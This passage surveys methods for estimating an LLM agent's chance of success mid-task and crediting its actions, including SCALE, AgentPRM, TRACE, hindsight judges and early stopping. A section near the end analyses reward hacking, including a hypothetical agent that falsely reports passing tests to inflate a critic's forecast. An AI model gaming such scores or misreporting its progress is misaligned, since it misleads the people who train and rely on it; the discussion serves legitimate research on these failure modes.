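More than a third of the benchmark's videos do not show enough to judge the task fully. For example, a camera on the robot's wrist may not show where an object ends up. Liang and colleagues compared clear and obstructed views of the same attempts, and 24 of 26 evaluators were less accurate with the obstructed view.

In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. Seven general-purpose models had to classify the second of two images as showing more or less progress than the first, and six of them chose "more" in 55% to 99% of cases. "Can't tell" was not an option, which explains part of this result. When the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed nearly constant. That is more sensible, but a constant score could also mean that the robot had stopped making progress.

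Extra camera views can help a model judge progress. GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments using either one view or three synchronised views. Its F1 score for setbacks, which combines the share of setbacks it detected with the share of its reports that were correct, rose from 0.35 with one view to 0.51 with three. With three views, it was also more accurate overall than a majority vote of its judgments from the separate views, so it was combining information from them. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into a single image, did not improve.

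## Language-model agents: estimating the chance of success during a task

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, such as a search engine or a file system, and adds each tool's output to the text. An agent may need dozens of tool calls to buy a product or research a question, and often the only reliable feedback is a check at the end.

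The record of the task so far, which includes the user's instructions, the agent's own messages, and its tool calls and their outputs, corresponds to the state of a game. The value of a record, like a win probability, is the chance that this agent will complete the task. The record is less complete than a scoreboard because it omits, for example, the contents of files the agent has not opened. The agent also writes part of the record, so if it wrongly reports that it has fixed a fault, that report becomes part of the state.

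### Completions, critics and direct questions

The most direct way to estimate the chance of success is to let the agent finish the task several times from the same point and count the successes. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from 16 completions has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, which is too large to tell most actions apart by their chance of success. Each step also needs its own set of completions. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that each completion executes more tool calls, which may change the environment. If the task involves sending an email, for example, each completion could send it again, so the method needs a simulator or a copy of the environment that can be reset.

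*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common rule that labels an action 1 if any of its completions succeeds, which does not estimate the action's chance of success. With 16 completions, an action that leads to success only 10% of the time gets that label with probability $1-0.9^{16}=81\%$.

A trained critic needs no extra completions. It learns from finished runs, with the final result as the label for every record, much as football models do. It can predict results fairly well and still be poor at comparing actions. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) sampled several actions from the same record, completed the task several times after each one, and checked whether a standard critic ranked the actions in the same order as the completions did. The critic's rankings were less accurate further from the end of the task, and approached random guessing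 for the earliest decisions. Noise in the completions explains some of this disagreement, especially between actions of similar value.

The last option is to ask a language model directly. The agent's own preference is a poor guide, according to a pilot analysis by Li and colleagues. At 49% of the points where they compared tools, the tool the agent ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative. Choosing between two tools at random would do about as well, although noisy success rates would pull any such figure towards 50%. Mistakes were also hard to undo. Of the failed runs, 95% could not be recovered by going back one step, and 76% could not be recovered by going back four. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate model to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed after each candidate tool call, before it makes the call.

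### Crediting an action with the change in the forecast

The method of Liu, Kai and colleagues, called SCALE, gives the critic two outputs. One predicts the total future reward, and the other predicts the chance $p_t$ that the task will succeed from the record at step $t$. The action taken there gets credit for the change $\delta_t=p_{t+1}-p_t$, the equivalent of win probability added (WPA). At the end of the run, the actual result $S$, which is 1 or 0, replaces the forecast. An action may pay off only later, so its credit also includes the later changes, with a weight that shrinks by a factor λ at each step:

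$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Suppose an agent has to move a report into a new folder and compare it with last year's version. The forecasts in this table are made up, and the last three columns show each action's credit.

| Action | Forecast before | Forecast after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the report | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 | +0.21 | +0.60 |
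| Moves it to the folder | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 | +0.13 | +0.45 |
| Adds the wrong older file | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| Swaps the file and compares | 0.30 | 1 (succeeds) | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.70 |

At λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, as they do in WPA, and the credit is the result minus the current forecast, $S-p_t$. The wrong-file action gets $1-0.70=+0.30$ because the run succeeded anyway. If the last action had failed, the first two actions would have received −0.40 and −0.55, although both were useful.

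For λ between 0 and 1, the credit is a weighted average of the later forecasts and the result, minus the current forecast. For the first action at λ = 0.5, the average is $0.5\times0.55+0.25\times0.70+0.125\times0.30+0.125\times1=0.61$, and subtracting 0.40 gives 0.21. If the critic is exact, the credit equals the action's advantage on average for every λ, and it is less noisy when λ is smaller. But a smaller λ also relies more on the critic. If each forecast can be wrong by up to five percentage points, the critic may misrank two actions whose true chances of success differ by less than about ten points.

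SCALE reduces this risk by giving the success credit less weight when the critic is unreliable. It compares the critic's Brier score with that of a constant forecast equal to the success rate $\bar S$, and multiplies the improvement by the share of the variance in results that the forecasts explain:

$$c=\left(1-\frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar S(1-\bar S)}\right)\left(1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S-p)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}\right)$$

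If either factor is negative, it counts as 0. When half the runs succeed, a critic with a Brier score of 0.15 has a first factor of $1-0.15/0.25=0.4$. If its average forecast equals the success rate, the second factor is also 0.4, so $c=0.16$. The two factors differ only when the critic's forecasts are too high or too low on average, so their product is usually close to the square of either one. Both are averages over many records, and neither measures how well the critic ranks the actions available at a given point.

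SCALE, using an open seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, completed 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld (household chores described in text), 66.5% in ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and 83.8% in WebShop (online shopping). These results are 2.9, 2.2 and 4.1 percentage points above the best competing method on each benchmark. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method, completed 80.4%, 24.0% and 68.7%.

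The next table shows how removing parts of SCALE affects scores with a newer Qwen model. BFCL-v4 tests function calls, and in AppWorld the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The scores are averages over four attempts at each task.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |
| SCALE without the success forecast | 43.25 | 39.91 |
| With the forecast, but no credit from it | 46.25 | 43.97 |
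| With credit for the next change only (λ = 0) | 39.75 | 31.14 |
| Full SCALE | 51.75 | 49.12 |

Crediting only the next change was worse than giving no success credit, which fits the evidence that critics are weak at single-step comparisons. Giving the full credit added about five points. The rest of the gain over PPO is harder to explain. SCALE without the success forecast should differ little from PPO, but it scored 7 and 13 points higher. Either the two methods differ in some other way or results vary a lot between training runs.

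### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues train a *process reward model*, which scores the individual steps of a run. It estimates what they call promise, the chance of success $Q(s_t,a_t)$ after an action, and progress, which is how much the action raised that chance. If the outcome of an action is certain and no reward comes before the end, the value of a state equals the promise of the action that led to it. Progress is then the difference between two consecutive promises:

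$$A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The network has only one output, and the training penalises errors in both the promise and the difference in promise between consecutive steps. If the network overrates two consecutive steps by 0.1 each, the difference is still right and its penalty is zero. If it overrates one by 0.1 and underrates the next by 0.1, the difference is off by 0.2 and its penalty is 0.04. Progress can be calculated from correct promise values, but including it in the training gives more weight to errors that would change an action's credit.

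Xi and colleagues justify the extra term with the example of an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. Leaving moves the agent away from its target page, but if logging in is necessary, a correct estimate of the chance of success would not fall. The example is therefore a better argument against measuring progress by how similar the current page is to the goal than for adding the extra term.

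The labels combine the network's own later estimates with the final result, as in TD(λ) with λ = 0.95. This method needed about half as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) as repeated completions did on WebShop, and a third as many in BabyAI, a simple grid world. It also gave slightly better results. When the process reward model chose among 64 finished WebShop runs, the chosen run succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained on repeated completions.

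The model can also guide a *beam search*, in which the agent tries several actions at each step and continues only from the highest-scoring ones. With 64 candidates per step, a small Qwen agent completed 76.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 54.5% when guided by a process reward model trained on steps labelled with their run's final result. In TextCraft, where the agent crafts items from a video game, the figures were 56.7% and 44.3%. Each test had only about 100 tasks. The WebShop difference is still clear, but the TextCraft difference is less than two standard errors.

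### How predictable the right answer becomes

A research question with a short known answer allows another measure. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, show the record to a frozen copy of the original model after each tool call and measure how probable the correct answer is as the next text. If $\bar\ell_k$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, the remaining gap is $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A tool call earns the logarithm of the factor by which it shrinks the gap:

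$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

If the gap goes from 4 to 2, stays at 2 and then falls to 0.5, the rewards for the three calls are 0.69, 0 and 1.39. Their sum is $\log(4/0.5)=2.08$, which depends only on the first and last gaps, so repeating a useless search adds nothing.

A search often returns only a list of links, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one. TRACE therefore takes a weighted average of each call's credit and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If the credits are 0 for a search, 1.39 for opening a link and 0 for the next call, the search's averaged credit is $0.8\times1.39/2.44=0.46$.

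The agent might still overlook the evidence or give the wrong answer, so this measure is not a chance of success. It also uses the correct answer, which the agent doesn't know, much as AlphaStar's critic used information hidden from its player. The final result therefore remains the main training signal. To train on that result, Tao and colleagues use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which runs each task several times and gives every action in a run the same credit, based on how the run's result compares with the group's average.

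On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions over a fixed set of documents, a Qwen model with four billion parameters answered 7.2% correctly before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. For a larger model, the figures were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. TRACE also scored higher than GRPO on three benchmarks that use the live web. In a separate test, crediting the plain change in log-probability gave 32.4%, and using the logarithm of the gap gave 35.5%. Tao and colleagues warn that each version in such tests was trained only once, so small differences are only suggestive.

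The measure also suits only short answers. A bug can have many correct fixes, and a good fix may look nothing like the reference solution.

### Asking whether an action helped

The chance of success and the usefulness of an action differ once the whole run is visible. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the task would succeed after each action in recorded ALFWorld runs, and whether the action helped achieve the goal. The models saw either the record up to the action or the complete run, with labels of success or failure removed.

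The table shows the average scores from JEV, a commercial model that outputs choices and probabilities instead of text, when it saw complete runs.

| Type of action | Will the task succeed? | Did the action help? |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a subgoal | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Changed nothing | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Within the same run, actions that completed a subgoal scored only 0.05 higher than useless ones on the first question but 0.36 higher on the second. A good forecaster should produce a small gap on the first question, because once the ending is known, the chance of success is 1 at every step of a successful run and 0 at every step of a failed one, so no action changes it. The second question still has different answers for different actions, because a run can contain both useful and useless steps whether it succeeds or fails. A critic avoids the problem with the first question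 because its input never includes later steps, even though its training labels come from them.

Hindsight helps most when an action prepares for a later one. In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug there cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. The table shows JEV's scores for whether each action helped.

| Action | Record up to the action | Complete run |
|---|---|---|
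| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The microwave actions gained credit when the heating became visible. But putting the cold mug away still scored higher than going to the microwave, so hindsight only partly corrected the mistake.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues then added JEV's scores to GRPO to train a small Qwen model. The table shows the share of tasks the trained agents completed.

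| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Will it succeed? Record up to the action | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Did it help? Record up to the action | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Will it succeed? Complete run | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Did it help? Complete run | 82.9% | 71.4% |

When JEV chose the actions itself, it completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks. Recognising from the result that heating the mug was useful is evidently easier than deciding beforehand to heat it. The scoring cost at most about $30 per training run.

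The comparison between the two questions is not entirely fair, because the training added each score itself, minus the group's average, rather than the change in score from one step to the next. A useless action in a run that was already going well would therefore get a high chance-of-success score, whereas SCALE would give it about zero. Using the change, $p_{t+1}-p_t$, might have improved the results in the second row. The GRPO figures also come from an earlier paper. The repeated tests used different random seeds for the same trained agents, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

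Another way to use hindsight is to ask how much more likely an action looks once the run is known to have succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{P(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

An action that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore 1.5 times as common among successful runs as among all runs from that state. The advantage is the difference between the same two chances instead of their ratio. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio by showing the agent's own model the successful ending and measuring the probability it then assigns to each action. The method's success rate was 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 66.1%. But it replaces the ratio's denominator with the average score of all actions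 in the run, so a routine action that would be likely anyway may get undeserved credit.

Judging an action by what followed can also reward luck. If an agent opens one of ten identical drawers and finds the key, the action helped, but it was no better a choice than opening any other drawer. Estimates made without hindsight would value all ten choices equally. Hindsight scores are unavailable while the agent is working, so they can't help it choose an action or decide when to stop.

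### When the agent learns to raise the estimate

An agent trained to raise an estimate of success, or one that uses the estimate to choose its actions, tends to favour whatever the estimate overrates. This can happen even without training the agent. The table shows how often agents completed WebShop tasks in Xi and colleagues' beam searches as the number of candidate actions per step increased. The outcome model learned to score finished runs. The last two rows use a larger agent than the first row.

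| What scores the actions | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model, smaller agent | 19.5% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Process model with final-result labels | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| AgentPRM | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

The smaller agent completed 30.5% of the tasks without search, so searching with a poor score made it much worse. As in OpenAI Five's draft, the highest score tends to be too high, and the excess grows with the number of candidates. If the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the excess averages about one standard deviation for four candidates and 2.3 for 64. Xi and colleagues suggest that the declines come from such errors or from *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the score should measure.

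The training results for TRACE show a similar pattern. Tripling the weight of the step credit raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 33.6% to 35.6%, but larger weights lowered it to 34.5% and then 31.1%. Tao and colleagues think the credit for making the answer predictable had begun to outweigh the reward for answering correctly. That is plausible, because an agent keeps the credit for finding evidence even if its final answer is wrong. But the decline alone doesn't prove that the agent had learned to exploit the measure.

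*Stop Summation* (2025), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, attributes this kind of exploitation to adding up the scores of the steps. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.7 each, and a wrong one has ten trivial steps that score 0.9 each and an error that scores 0.1. The wrong solution has the higher total, 9.1 against 2.8. The paper proposes instead to value each step by the lowest score from that step onward, which gives 0.7 at the start of the correct solution and 0.1 at the start of the wrong one. Extra steps can then never raise the value. In the paper's experiments, training with the sum collapsed early, while training with the minimum worked about as well as training on checked answers.

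The minimum suits a proof, because one wrong step can invalidate the rest, but agents can often undo a mistake, for example by clicking the back button. In the four-step example, the lowest forecast after an action was 0.30, even though the agent corrected the mistake and succeeded. The objection to sums applies only to sums of scores. When changes in a forecast are added up, the intermediate forecasts cancel out, as in potential-based shaping, so unnecessary steps don't raise the total.

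Even so, an agent could exploit the forecast through what it writes in the record. Suppose it falsely reports that all its tests have passed, the forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and its next action ends the task in failure. At λ = 0, the false report gets +0.5 and the last action gets −0.9. The total is correctly −0.4, but training would reinforce the false report and penalize the last action instead. At λ = 1, the report gets −0.4. Unlike a frozen judge, SCALE's critic can also learn that such reports don't predict success, because SCALE keeps retraining it on the agent's latest runs.

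Some researchers avoid learned step scores for this reason. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) reward explicit milestones instead in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Their training raised an open model's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of website tasks, from 6.4% to 43.0%. They accept that their added rewards lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because nobody knows the true potentials in such a complex environment. But another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether the agent has reached each milestone, so an agent might still learn to earn rewards for milestones it hasn't reached.

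### Stopping a hopeless run

Forecasts can also be used to save computing time by stopping runs that will probably fail. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compare the model's chance of success with the worth of a fallback, such as handing the question to a person. If the fallback is worth 0.3 of a correct answer, their rule stops the model when its chance of success falls below 30%. They prove that, with a correct value function, this rule is never worse on average than always continuing.

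They tested the rule on language models solving mathematics problems, using a small network that reads the model's internal activations after every token. On competition problems, Phi-3 normally answered 16% correctly. When the rule stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, against 34% for the best simpler method. The accuracy of a Qwen model's answers rose from 43% to 91%. These gains come from answering fewer questions. Phi-3 answered only $0.1\times64\%=6.4\%$ of all problems correctly, so stopping was worthwhile only if each fallback was worth more than $(0.16-0.064)/0.9=0.11$ of a correct answer.

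Calibration matters if someone sets the threshold for stopping a run based on the value of the fallback. If the aim is just to stop the worst tenth of runs, only the ranking of the runs matters.

The rule can stop too early when the next step will provide information. Suppose a run has a 28% chance of success, and the next step will show that the chance is either 56% or zero, with equal probability. If the fallback is worth 0.3, the rule stops now and gets 0.3. Waiting one step gives $0.5\times0.56+0.5\times0.3=0.43$ on average, minus any penalty for the extra step. This should matter more for agents with tools, because a single search can show whether a task is possible. Stopping an agent may also leave a half-finished order or a missing file. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting the value of the fallback depend on the state, but they have not tested this or tried their method on agents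 with tools.

The formula for blown leads also gives an upper limit on the share of successes lost under such a rule. If an agent starts with a 50% chance of success and its forecasts are correct, stopping it when the forecast falls to 10% loses at most 11% of the successes. In practice, someone has to check the forecasts against final results, which stopped runs don't provide. Letting a random sample of runs continue past the stopping point to the end would provide those results.

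### Partial credit for unfinished tasks

Partial credit can measure the work already done or the chance of finishing it. AppWorld's score is the share of checks that the final state passes, and WebShop's score measures how well the purchased item matches the request. Such scores distinguish near misses from complete failures, but they can rank methods differently than completion rates do. With the smaller Qwen model on WebShop, a rival method, CAPO, had a higher average score than SCALE (86.4 against 85.3) but completed fewer tasks (76.6% against 78.1%).

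A score for completed work can also have little to do with the chance of success. In a ScienceWorld task described by Liu, Kai and colleagues, the agent had to select a living thing and move it to an orange box. It earned 0.08 points for looking around and 0.50 for selecting a bird's egg. They took the benchmark's success criterion from earlier work, and it can count a run as successful if it reaches the step limit with any score above zero. An agent that looked around and then did nothing useful could therefore pass. Their critic learned to predict success under this criterion, so its forecasts for ScienceWorld don't estimate the chance of completing the whole task.

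Scoring an unfinished run by its forecast chance of success gives credit for getting close. But the forecast depends on which agent finishes the run. From the same half-repaired program, one agent might succeed 80% of the time and another 30%. As with player ratings, a fair comparison of the work done so far in two runs assumes that the same agent finishes both.

A critic can also be biased towards one agent. If it was trained on that agent's runs, it may misjudge another agent that behaves differently. If the agent was also trained against the critic, it may have learned to produce records that the critic scores too highly. If 40% of an agent's runs are unfinished and the critic overrates them by ten percentage points, the agent's average score rises by four points, about as much as SCALE's largest gain over its best rival. More runs would not remove this error. The unbiased corrections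 used in poker would remove it, but they need a real result for every run.

Before comparing agents by their estimated chances of success, researchers should give them the same tasks, tools, step limits and definition of success. They should then let some unfinished runs continue and compare the forecasts with the results separately for each agent, because a critic that is calibrated for all agents together could still overrate one and underrate another. For forecasts near 50%, detecting an error of five percentage points takes about 400 completed runs per agent.
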